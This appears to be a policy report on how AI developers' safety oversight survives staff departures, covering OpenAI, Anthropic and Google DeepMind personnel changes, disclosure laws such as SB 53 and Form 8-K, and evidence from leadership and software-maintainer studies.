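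The dismissals can weaken informal influence even if OpenAI was right. A researcher who does not know why Korbak was dismissed will probably avoid calling METR about a strange result, because they have no duty to call and doing so might end their career. The three therefore asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organizations. The request is sensible whichever side is right, since a clear rule would also make real violations easier to prove.

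After losing their informal influence, the researchers had to ask for help from people who held formal posts. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could act on their request because it can require changes to the company's safety procedures, but it has no published power to review the dismissals.

OpenAI continued to work with outside evaluators, and in November it announced a program that puts some of them inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics found the evaluators' access much narrower than Altman had promised. Some arrangements that used to depend on personal contacts now have written terms. These will remain in place when the next employee leaves, but they may permit less than a trusted employee could have arranged.

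### Robinson's case for redundancy

Robinson explained his resignation in The Atlantic on October 3. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His resignation has no reported connection to the three dismissals.

Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. The company releases products, looks for problems and then improves its guardrails. He argued that this method guarantees periodic failures that get bigger as the models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that AI companies should operate "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with layers of redundancy so that one human error cannot lead to disaster.

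Redundancy means having a backup for any part that might fail. Robinson was writing about mistakes, but his argument applies equally to departures. If only one analyst would notice that a test is too easy, the company has no backup when that analyst is ill, distracted or gone. Robinson added that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. This is one employee's impression of a large company, but people from those fields are used to designing procedures that still work when an individual fails.

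His essay is also evidence that a well-placed insider may have little informal influence. Probably few people knew the evidence behind those 12 launches better than he did. Yet when he considered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, he wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". He concluded that much of the pressure for safety must come from outside the company.

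OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. That week, OpenAI had shelved the launch of a new version of Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. This is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders could still act on a bad result, but it doesn't address Robinson's worry about what happens when the person who should find one misses it.

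### Influence with and without a post

Informal influence is most useful for dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had no settled procedure, and the commitments on monitorability that Balesni was working toward did not yet exist. An officer who performed only the duties listed in a framework would not have taken part in either effort.

Informal influence can also strengthen a post that has little formal authority. SAG can only advise, but if the chief executive has learned that its chair is usually right, a "no" from the chair may in practice stop a launch. The next chair will have the same right to give advice, but the chief executive may ignore it.

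Formal authority can fail in the opposite way, as it did when Sutskever and his fellow directors could not make Altman's dismissal last.

An advocate whose influence depends on the chief executive's trust has to protect that trust, perhaps by saving objections for the worst cases or by phrasing them so mildly that they are easy to ignore. Advocates who agree with the chief executive on most things will keep their access longest. Informal advocates can also be wrong, and nobody outside the conversation can check their reasoning or hold them responsible for it.

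A formal post is worth more than informal influence for recurring decisions, such as whether to release a model. An executive can ignore an informal objection, but Anthropic's chief executive cannot approve a Risk Report without the Responsible Scaling Officer's agreement. This difference matters most when a launch is late and competitors are ahead, because the chief executive then has the strongest reason to stop listening to advisers. For new kinds of danger, a company has to rely on informal advocates until it writes a rule, and the longer it waits, the more it stands to lose if one of them leaves.

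### Lost people or changed priorities?

If a safeguard depended on a person, it should weaken after that person leaves and recover if the company finds an equally strong successor. If it weakened because the company's priorities changed, the decline should start while the person is still there, and a successor should make little difference. Sutskever's case complicates this test because a person can lose influence months before leaving.

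Another case from 2024 suggests that one departure can lead to others. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, announced her resignation soon afterwards and cited a change in culture since many important colleagues had left.

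| Case at OpenAI | Evidence of dependence on a person | Evidence of changed priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2023–24 | The team ended within days of its leaders' departure | It was short of computing power while both leaders were still there |
| AGI Readiness, October 2024 | The team ended when Brundage left, and Campbell followed | OpenAI chose to disband the team instead of appointing a new leader |
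| Mission Alignment, February 2026 | None, since its leader stayed at the company | OpenAI moved all seven employees to other teams |
| The three dismissals, October 2026 | Work with METR and other companies relied on the researchers' contacts | OpenAI removed the researchers itself, but says safety concerns played no part |
| Robinson's resignation, October 2026 | He had led 12 safety reports | He left because of a culture that he had been unable to change |

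Mission Alignment, which OpenAI created only in September 2024, is the clearest case of changed priorities, or at least of a changed organization. Platformer reports that its leader, Joshua Achiam, stayed on as chief futurist.

Superalignment's shortage of computing power probably reflected both the company's priorities and the standing of the team's leaders. The company's priorities determined how much the team would get by default, but its leaders could get more if they had enough standing. The shortage came before Sutskever and Leike left, so their departures cannot have caused it, but a co-founder who still had Altman's confidence might have obtained the chips.

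The best evidence of whether the dismissals changed OpenAI's priorities will be what happens to the talks between companies on monitorability. If other employees resume the talks, and OpenAI's leaders support them as Balesni believed they had supported him, then OpenAI lost three people but kept the priority. If the talks stop, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company no longer wants an agreement or its researchers are afraid to call competitors.

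## What outsiders can learn about changes in safety posts

It should be easier to find out who holds a safety post than to judge whether a company's priorities have changed. But AI developers seldom formally announce that a safety post has a new holder, and the public learned of five recent changes in five different ways.

| Change | How the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan succeeds Sam McCandlish as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), October 2024 | Anthropic's announcement of a new version of its policy | None apparent |
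| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela gives up the post of OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, March 2025 | His own LinkedIn post | About three weeks |
| Dylan Scandinaro takes that post, February 2026 | A post on X by the chief executive, Sam Altman | Not known |
| OpenAI puts its safety teams under Mia Glaese, July 2026 | A leaked memo to staff | A few days at most |
| Scandinaro moves to other work, end of July 2026 | Press reports, which OpenAI partly disputed on August 18 | At most about three weeks |

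Only Anthropic reported the change alongside the policy that gives the post its powers. The public heard about the other four changes because an employee, an executive or a leaker chose to mention them.

The table leaves out the longest delays, which concern facts that OpenAI did not announce. It did not tell the public that the Preparedness post was vacant after Candela left, and Altman advertised the job only nine months later. In April 2025, a spokesperson told a journalist that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for two months. The new Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published at almost the same time, describes SAG's duties but names none of its members.

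Similarly, in August 2026, OpenAI named Saachi Jain as the executive who oversees the Preparedness team's work only when it disputed the report about that team, according to The Next Web. Both times, OpenAI identified an important overseer only because a journalist was already writing about the subject.

Disclosure is probably slower than these cases suggest, because outsiders can measure the delay only for changes that become public. If Anthropic had quietly replaced Kaplan in the summer of 2026, his departure would not be in the table. NeuronFeed's profile page *Jared Kaplan* lists him as RSO since October 2024, but pages like this often stay unchanged after their subject leaves the post.

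Outsiders also cannot rely on news of resignations, because all four people known to have given up one of these two posts stayed at their company in another job. The Next Web cites Business Insider's count of twelve executives who had left OpenAI in 2026, which would not include Scandinaro because he stayed.

### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its "internal governance practices" for making sure staff follow the framework. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

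A developer can meet this requirement by describing a post without naming the holder. The text then stays the same when the holder leaves, so the developer has nothing new to publish. OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive six months after SB 53 took effect, but the public still learned of the change from a leaked memo.

A vacancy could still put a developer in breach of SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about how they do so. If a framework promises that a safety officer will review every model before release, and the company releases one while the post is empty, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The attorney general would first have to find out, most likely from an employee. The law protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they report a violation.

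The RSO's powers come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, but Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. Anthropic might therefore be able to alter the post in the policy without triggering California's 30-day deadline, unless the compliance framework describes the post too. Anthropic does publish changes to the policy, but under its own rules.

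New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

The public would learn little from a duty to designate someone on its own, because a developer could appoint a person in an internal memo and replace them a month later without publishing anything. The duty would be more useful to an investigator, who could ask who was responsible on the day a company released a dangerous model. If the post had been vacant, the company would have to admit it, but only then, perhaps a year after the release.

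Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed its chapter on safety and security, while Meta declined to sign the Code. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it works.

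The Code also describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough, in which the executive who supports and monitors risk management is not also responsible for research or product development. Neither of Anthropic's known RSOs would have qualified, because both ran technical work, and Glaese would not qualify either. The companies may still comply, since they can give this responsibility to someone else or satisfy the Code in another way. But the EU has accepted much the same separation for AI developers that it requires of banks.

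A signatory to the Code has five business days after confirming an update to its framework to give the EU's AI Office access to the new text. It does not have to update the framework when someone new takes a post if the framework identifies people only by their posts. If a post stayed empty for months, nobody would be carrying out a responsibility that the company had promised to allocate, and the AI Office could object. But the Code does not require the company to report the vacancy, and the public may see only a summary of the framework.

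### When a listed company must report a departure

US securities law has a much faster rule, which exists to inform investors. Item 5.02 of Form 8-K gives a listed company four business days to report the departure of certain people. Latham & Watkins' *Desktop Reference* (2024) lists them as directors; the chief executive, the president, and the chief financial, accounting and operating officers; anyone who performs similar functions; and the "named executive officers", whose pay the company has to disclose.

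Staff guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2017) says the reporting period normally starts when an officer gives notice of a decision to resign, not when the officer leaves. If a covered officer gave notice on Friday, December 11, 2026, the company would have to report the resignation by Thursday, December 17, even if the officer stayed until March. Under the same deadline, OpenAI would have had to report Candela's move by about March 28, 2025, more than two weeks before he mentioned it on LinkedIn.

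No safety post is on the list, so the rule covers a safety officer only if that person also holds a listed job or earns enough to be a named executive officer. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), the named executive officers include the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three best-paid of the other executive officers. An executive officer is, roughly, someone who runs a main part of the company or makes policy for it.

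At Alphabet, this almost certainly excludes the people who lead Google DeepMind's safety councils. The SEC's guidance treats changes of principal officers as a matter for the listed company itself, which is Alphabet. The departure of Lila Ibrahim or Helen King would require a notice only if she were one of Alphabet's three best-paid executive officers. Even the end of Demis Hassabis's daily leadership of DeepMind in August 2026 would have required one only if Alphabet had listed him among its own officers.

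Microsoft's position is less clear, because the February 2025 version of its framework gave final decisions to executive officers or their delegates. The rule probably covers some of those officers. Microsoft would report that one of them had left a top management job, but investors might not realize that the company had also lost a person who made decisions about dangerous models. It would not have to report a delegate's departure. Similarly, Meta has to report the departure of the senior decision-makers who reviewed risks under its earlier policy only if they are also listed officers.

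Anthropic has been subject to the rule since it went public in November 2026. A company with revenue above $1.25 billion must follow the full pay disclosure rules from the time it lists, according to Davis Polk's *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies*, and Anthropic did not claim smaller "emerging growth company" status in its S-1. The rule covers its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, because of their titles. If Kaplan is still RSO, the rule covers him only if he is an executive officer and his pay put him among the top three.

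A wealthy co-founder may not be among a company's highest-paid officers, because companies rank officers by total pay for the year, including new grants of shares, rather than by the value of shares they already own. A co-founder on an ordinary salary could rank below an executive who joined that year with a large grant.

Even if Kaplan is on the list, Anthropic might not have to report that he had stopped being RSO. SEC staff say a notice is due when a named officer leaves the position the company listed in its most recent filing on pay. If that filing lists Kaplan as chief science officer, he could hand the RSO post to a colleague and keep his main job without Anthropic having to file a notice. McCandlish made this kind of change in 2024.

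The staff guidance also says that removing an officer's duties can count as a termination even if the title stays the same. If Anthropic listed Kaplan's position as "chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer", it would find it much harder to argue that it didn't have to report his loss of the second role. Whether the public learns of the next succession could therefore depend on how a filing words the officer's position.

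The form is also a poor guide to how long a vacancy lasts. Companies must report new appointments to the top jobs, such as chief executive and president, but Latham & Watkins's list of these appointments does not include other named executive officers. If an RSO who was a named executive officer left Anthropic, investors would learn when the vacancy began but might never receive notice that it had ended.

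### People outside the securities rule

Several people with important powers over safety are not officers. Anthropic now has to report when a director leaves, so the public would learn if a seat filled by the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) became empty. If a director resigned over a disagreement about the company's operations or policies that its executives knew of, Anthropic would also have to describe the disagreement. But the LTBT's trustees are neither directors nor officers of the company, so one of them could leave without a notice.

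OpenAI would have a similar gap if it listed its shares. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee that can halt a release, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, not the company's, so a rule about the company's directors would not cover his departure. The foundation's annual tax return lists its directors, but a charity can file that return almost two years after a change early in the tax year.

The SEC may soon narrow the rule further. On November 13, 2026, it proposed limiting named executive officers to the people who had served as chief executive or chief financial officer during the year. Most companies would then have two instead of five, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). An RSO could no longer qualify as a named executive officer through high pay. Morrison Foerster adds that a company could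 voluntarily publish other executives' pay without bringing them under the rule on departures.

The stated purpose of the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) is to simplify pay reports while keeping the information that matters to investors. The loss of departure notices is a side effect, and it would matter more for safety posts than for most others because no other rule would require companies to report those departures. A company might still announce an important departure for business reasons. If the SEC adopts the proposal in 2027, companies whose financial year is the calendar year will have to apply it in their 2029 proxy statements and may do so in 2028. The present rules continue until then.

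| Rule | What the developer must disclose | Deadline | Must it disclose a vacancy alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Its framework and material changes to it, to the public | 30 days after a material change | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Its framework, to the public | Set by the act for changes to the framework | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Its framework and updates, to the AI Office | Five business days after it confirms an update | No |
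| Form 8-K, Item 5.02 | The departure of directors and listed officers, to the public | Four business days | No, but it must report the departure that causes one if the holder is on the list |

### What outside trackers record

Because the law leaves these gaps, outsiders depend on people who follow the companies. Most of these people track something other than who holds a post.

Incident databases collect cases in which an AI system caused or could have caused harm. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs one that uses AI to help sort news reports. Its entry on the Preparedness team, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, classifies the event as a "hazard" because the loss of dedicated oversight could plausibly lead to harm. The entry does not name Scandinaro or Jain. It states as fact that OpenAI dissolved the team and does not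 mention the company's denial.

The OECD warns that the entry does not represent its official views, and the summary is labelled as AI-generated. A researcher counting entries in the database could easily miss both points. The more serious problem is that the OECD's entry, The Next Web's article and other coverage all come from one Financial Times report, so someone who found the claim in four places might think that four sources had confirmed it.

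A database of this kind is also unlikely to record an ordinary succession, because no incident occurs when one competent RSO hands over to another. A vacancy is likely to appear only if a journalist connects it to something dangerous, so the database will contain a higher proportion of alarming changes than a complete list of holders would.

Safety indexes compare companies at regular intervals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published three editions of its AI Safety Index between December 2024 and December 2025. Its panel of experts gives each company grades in several areas, including governance and accountability. A governance grade can show whether a company has a sensible structure, but not who held a post on a particular day.

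An index that checks on one day every six months whether each post is filled would miss more than half of 12-week vacancies. A vacancy of that length that starts at a random time has about a 46 percent chance of including the day of the check. Scandinaro's whole time as Head of Preparedness could also fit between two editions.

Watchdog groups can check more often. One of them, the Midas Project, has kept a log of edits to AI companies' safety policies. This works well for changes to the text, such as those OpenAI made in April 2025 and Google DeepMind made in 2026, but it cannot detect a change in who holds a post if the text stays the same. Someone who compared only the frameworks would have missed Candela's move and Scandinaro's appointment and departure.

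Journalists have found most of what outsiders know about the people who hold these posts. They can ask a company direct questions, and OpenAI's answers in April 2025 and August 2026 were more informative than its published frameworks. But journalists tend to write about a post when there is a leak, a conflict or a famous name involved. In June 2025, for example, nobody reported that the Preparedness post had been vacant for three months, although that would have been as important as the original departure.

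News outlets also make mistakes when they work quickly. The Next Web admits that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before repeating the Financial Times's report. It added OpenAI's denial at the top and left the original article unchanged, which lets readers see both accounts but leaves the disputed claim in the headline. The article counts Preparedness as the third safety structure that OpenAI has taken apart, but that count includes a team that OpenAI says still exists and omits the Mission Alignment team.

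An outsider can reduce these errors by keeping a dated list of post holders and writing "unconfirmed" beside a name when the last good evidence is old. Kaplan's name would have that label now. Repeating the last known name without the label would make the list look more complete, but it would treat a lack of news as evidence that nothing had changed.

### Should companies have to name the holder?

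Safety officers can reasonably object to appearing on such a list, because someone who can delay a valuable model is a natural target for angry investors, activists, criminals or a foreign intelligence service. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after it received a threat. An officer who fears harassment may also hesitate to refuse a model, or be so eager to appear strict that their decisions get worse.

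The risk of publishing a name depends on the post. Kaplan is a co-founder whose role Anthropic has already announced, so confirming that he still has it would add little risk. An ordinary member of SAG may have no public profile, and publishing the name would expose someone whom strangers could not easily have found. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority keeps a public register that names senior managers at banks, including chief risk officers. They seem to cope with being named, though they probably attract less hostility than people who make decisions about the most powerful AI models.

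A company can avoid most of the danger by reporting on the post instead of the person. For example, OpenAI could have published this in late March 2025: "The post of Head of Preparedness became vacant on March 24. There is no acting head. The Safety Advisory Group continues to review models, and we expect to appoint a successor by June 30." This notice would have made the vacancy public without including a name or the reason for the departure, which might be private or medical.

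If a notice omits the new holder's name, readers cannot judge whether that person has ever tested a model or is a close friend of the chief executive. The company could still disclose whether the holder also runs research or product work, since that describes the job rather than the person. It could also give the name and qualifications to a regulator in confidence, much as US airlines must notify the aviation regulator when a safety director leaves.

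Colleagues and well-connected journalists would often guess who the person was. But they can usually find out already, so the notice would mainly help people with no contacts inside the company. It would also give them a date to check later events against. In the example, if OpenAI had missed its June 30 target, anyone could have asked why the next day.

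## Evidence on whether written roles outlast the people who hold them

The closest evidence on how much of a safeguard remains after the person responsible for it leaves comes from national governments, ordinary companies and software projects. An ideal study would replace safety officers at random at many AI developers, keep the written rules the same, and compare decisions before and after, but no such study appears to exist.

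### When a national leader dies in office

Countries often change leaders because the economy is doing badly, so comparing growth before and after an ordinary change of leader can't show whether the leader made the difference. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. For each of 57 usable cases from 1945 to 2000, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with average growth in the five years after.

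Growth varies from one five-year period to the next anyway, so they asked whether it changed more than usual around a death. If leaders' quality has a standard deviation of 1, their model gives

variance of the change in growth = 2σ²/*T* + 2θ²(1 − ρ).

The first term is ordinary variation, where σ² is the variance of yearly growth and *T* is the number of years in each period. In the second term, θ is the effect of a leader's quality on growth, and ρ is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next one's.

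The variance was 31 percent higher around deaths than the first term alone would predict. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Growth did not change on average after a death, because some successors did better and others did worse.

Jones and Olken found that the effect came from autocracies, where they estimated it at 2.1 percentage points. They detected no effect in democracies. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where there were no political parties or no legislature. They concluded, as Max Weber had suggested, that individual leaders matter where institutions are weak.

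If the same is true of safety posts, a change of officer should affect a company less when other people can enforce the rules the officer works under. But similar successors can also produce a stable result. The formula's second term disappears if θ is 0, meaning leaders have no influence, or if ρ is 1, meaning every successor is just like the last leader. A safety post could keep the same standard for years because the company kept choosing like-minded people, and lose it as soon as the company chose someone different.

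Later researchers have confirmed that leaders matter but disagree about whether they matter less in democracies. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) measured how well leaders' terms explain a country's growth, then shuffled the order of the leaders 1,000 times and measured again. The real order explained growth better than all but three of the shuffled ones, and the effects were larger in autocracies. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated each leader's contribution separately and found that leaders in non-democratic countries were no more likely than those in democracies to have a statistically significant effect. The claim that constraints reduce a leader's influence is therefore plausible but not settled.

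Easterly and Pennings found that a country's average growth during a leader's time in office is largely useless as a measure of what that leader contributed. Judging an AI developer's safety officer by results could be similarly misleading, because a year with few incidents may owe more to the models the company happened to build than to the officer.

### When an executive is in hospital

An officer can also be away for weeks while still holding the post. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, used Danish hospital records to study such absences at 12,753 firms between 1996 and 2012. They compared each firm's results under the same chief executive in years with and without a hospital stay.

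A ten-day hospital stay reduced operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8 percent of its average. Time away from work was usually much longer than the stay itself. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who were not hospitalized.

Poor company performance might make an executive ill, which would reverse cause and effect. To check this, Bennedsen and colleagues looked separately at illnesses that medical research does not link to stress. They also looked at the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment until a quiet month. Both checks gave similar results.

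Hospital stays by other senior managers, whose position is closer to a safety officer's, had about half the effect of losing the chief executive. That effect was large in family firms and in firms with no board, which fits the idea that an individual matters more when few others share power.

These results may overstate the effect at a large AI developer. The firms were small and medium-sized, according to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches, and small firms have fewer people who can step in. Profit is also a poor measure of caution, as in the bank studies.

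Berry and Fowler also studied chief executives and found little evidence that they influence their firms' performance, though the method used can miss small effects. This is compatible with the finding of Bennedsen and colleagues, who measured what happens when nobody fully does the job. Berry and Fowler tested whether some chief executives do it better than others. A firm can suffer badly without a chief executive even if most competent candidates would do equally well.

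OpenAI's experience with an empty Preparedness post therefore says little about what would have happened if it had filled the post with someone lenient. (The bank studies don't answer this either, because they compare risk officers at different banks, not successive officers at the same one.)

### How to compute a truck factor

Software engineers measure key-person dependence with the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose loss would put a project in serious trouble. The name refers to developers being hit by a truck. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculate it from a project's record of changes.

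They start by working out who knows each file well enough to maintain it. Each developer gets a score for each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × *FA* + 0.164 × *DL* − 0.321 × ln(1 + *AC*)

*FA* is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, *DL* is the number of changes the developer made to it, and *AC* is the number of changes other people made. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75 percent of the highest score for that file.

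Suppose a safety team of four keeps its tests, threat models and instructions in 20 files. Three of the four have worked on one of the tests:

| Person | Created the file? | Own changes | Others' changes | Score | Share of highest score | Author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | Yes | 10 | 21 | 5.04 | 87% | Yes |
| Piotr | No | 20 | 11 | 5.78 | 100% | Yes |
| Hugo | No | 1 | 30 | 2.35 | 41% | No |

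The same calculation for all 20 files gives this result:

| Authors | Files |
|---|---|
| Noor alone | 8 |
| Noor and Piotr | 3 |
| Piotr alone | 4 |
| Elena alone | 3 |
| Hugo alone | 2 |

The method now repeatedly removes the person with the most files until fewer than half of the files still have an author. Noor has 11 files, so she is removed first, which leaves 12 files, or 60 percent, with an author. Removing Piotr next leaves 5 files, or 25 percent, so the truck factor is 2.

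If Noor taught Hugo to maintain five of the files that only she knows, the truck factor would rise to 3, because half of the files would still have an author after she and Piotr left. But if Elena's three files contain the only working tests for biological weapons, her departure alone would stop those tests, whether the team's truck factor is 2 or 3. Some of the developers whom Avelino and colleagues surveyed criticized the method for treating all files as equally important.

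The truck factor can also change greatly depending on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Apple computers, had a truck factor of 250 when the researchers included thousands of installation recipes that volunteers had contributed, and 2 when they left the recipes out. A safety team that counted every test result as a file could likewise appear less dependent on a few people than it is.

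AI-written code makes it even harder to estimate who knows a project, because the record may list a developer as the author of code that an AI wrote and the developer barely understands. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how such code affects these estimates.

Avelino and colleagues applied their method to 133 popular projects and found a truck factor of 1 or 2 in 65 percent of them. They then surveyed the projects' developers, who agreed at least partly in 53 percent of valid answers that losing the people the method had identified would cause trouble. Developers most often mentioned documentation as a way to soften such a loss, in 36 answers, compared with 15 for an active community and 10 for automatic tests. One developer objected that the real loss is institutional memory, which can't be measured automatically unless all of a project's communication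 is public.

### How often software projects recover

In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) followed 1,932 popular projects to see what happened when all the main developers left. They counted a developer as gone after a year without a contribution. By that measure, 315 projects lost all their main developers, and 128 of those (41 percent) recovered by attracting at least one new main developer.

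In 86 percent of the recoveries, only one new main developer took over. Most of the rescued projects probably depended on one person again.

In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with 36,464 projects, including many less popular ones. About 90 percent had lost all their main developers at least once, and only 27 percent of those recovered. Popular projects have more users who need them to work, and Avelino and colleagues found that this need was the most common reason people gave for taking over a project. An AI developer may have no one who needs a safety test as much, especially if the test mostly delays launches.

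Authority was also a problem. Five of the 27 developers who answered a question about obstacles said they had trouble getting access to the project's main repository, sometimes because the people who could grant it had disappeared. Without access, they could not approve changes, though they had the skill to continue the work. A written post should avoid this problem because its powers pass to the successor.

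These were mostly volunteer projects, whereas a company with money can hire a replacement. Both studies also define recovery by activity, so a project counts as recovered even if its new main developer accepts careless work that the old one would have rejected.

### The AI cases side by side

The table below applies four questions to the personnel changes at AI developers between 2024 and 2026. The three disbanded OpenAI teams had no power over releases, so the question about strictness does not apply to them.

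| Change | Did the post or team continue? | Did the procedure continue? | Did decisions become stricter or laxer? | Can outsiders tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), McCandlish to Kaplan, October 2024 | Yes | Yes, but under a new version of the policy | Unknown | They can see the holder and the text, but not the strictness |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, new trustees, 2026 | Yes | Partly; one board seat stayed empty for months | Unknown | They can see the members |
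| OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, Madry to Candela, July 2024 | Yes | Apparently | Unknown | No |
| The same post after Candela, March 2025 | Empty for over ten months | Release reviews did; the required monthly report did not | Mixed signs | Partly, from system cards |
| The same post after Scandinaro, July 2026 | Unclear | Apparently | No sign of loosening | Partly |
| OpenAI's head of safety systems, Heidecke to Jain, July 2026 | Yes, at first with an interim head | Apparently | No sign of loosening | Partly |
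| OpenAI's Superalignment team, May 2024 | No | OpenAI moved the research elsewhere | Does not apply | Partly, from former staff |
| OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, October 2024 | No | Unknown | Does not apply | They can see that the team ended |
| OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, February 2026 | No, although its leader stayed at OpenAI | Unknown; staff joined other teams | Does not apply | They can see that the team ended |
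| OpenAI's three dismissed researchers, October 2026 | They held no oversight post | Work with outside evaluators continued | Unknown | Partly |
| David Robinson, who led OpenAI's safety reports, October 2026 | He held no oversight post | Unknown | Unknown | Partly, since the reports are public |
| Google's RESIN team after Gennai, early 2024 | No, Google split it up | Unclear | Unknown | No |
| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, 2026 | Apparently | Unknown | Unknown | No |

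The table gives some evidence that written duties survive a change of people. Anthropic kept its RSO, and OpenAI kept reviewing models before release. Both companies had written these duties into their frameworks. OpenAI ended three teams that had no duties under its framework. The Preparedness team's monthly report is especially informative because it stopped being mandatory when OpenAI removed it from the framework, while the reviews that stayed in the framework continued.

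However, these duties may have lasted for reasons other than being written down. A company is more likely to write down a task it already intends to keep, and it would probably review new models before release even without a rule. OpenAI reportedly never kept its written pledge of computing power to the Superalignment team, which suggests that a commitment also needs a deadline and someone who can demand that the company meet it.

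### Why outsiders can't compare strictness

There is almost no evidence on whether successors are as strict as their predecessors, and more transparency would only partly help because safety officers make too few decisions. Suppose one officer refuses 10 percent of the models submitted for approval and the successor refuses 5 percent. A researcher would need about 435 decisions from each officer to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference with a standard statistical test. At one decision every six weeks, each officer would have to serve for about 50 years.

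Detecting a much larger drop in the refusal rate, from 40 percent to 10 percent, would take fewer decisions, 32 from each officer. Making that many would still take each officer almost four years, longer than anyone is known to have held one of these posts. The calculation also assumes that the models are equally dangerous and that outsiders hear about every refusal, and neither is true.

A refusal rate can also be misleading. *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August 2026 after finding the model significantly better at cybersecurity tasks. The people in charge may have become more cautious or applied their old standard to a more dangerous model.

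A better method would be to give a former officer and the current one the same old case files, with the outcomes removed, and ask each what they would have decided. Even 20 cases could reveal a large difference, because both officers would be judging the same evidence. A company could do this today, but outsiders could not without the files.

Other things also tend to change when a new person takes a safety post. Anthropic replaced its RSO and its policy at the same time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI changed the leadership of its safety teams within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face and while it was preparing to list its shares. The Next Web reports that Sam Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Any of these could have made decisions stricter or laxer, whoever held the safety posts.

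Comparing companies does not solve this. Anthropic relies on a single officer and OpenAI on an advisory group, but the companies also differ in who controls the board, how staff see their leaders and which models they build. If one made better decisions, nobody could attribute the difference to the form of its safety post. The committee calculation doesn't solve it either, because its figures are invented.

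### The executives who fill a post can rewrite it

The most serious objection to relying on written roles is that AI developers write their own. A chief executive who dislikes a safety officer's powers can appoint a more agreeable officer or help to change the powers. If the same people control both the appointment and the powers, a written role may last only as long as they want it to, so its survival doesn't show that the text constrained them.

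Considerable evidence supports this objection. OpenAI removed the Preparedness team's duties from its framework, Anthropic took away the RSO's power to limit training, and Google DeepMind stopped naming its councils, all without breaking any rule.

A role's written definition can even be replaced sooner than the person who holds the role. If Kaplan is still RSO, he has held the post under at least five versions of the policy that defines it. Studying Kaplan might have been a better way to predict Anthropic's decisions over those two years than studying version 2.0 of the policy.

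Jones and Olken's results are consistent with this objection. A legislature restrains an autocrat only if the autocrat cannot close it, and many autocracies have had impressive constitutions. The finding about constraints would therefore apply to an AI developer only if someone other than management can block a change to the rules.

Defenders of written roles can answer that revising a written role is harder than quietly changing practice. A revision usually leaves a public record, which gives employees, journalists and regulators something to object to.

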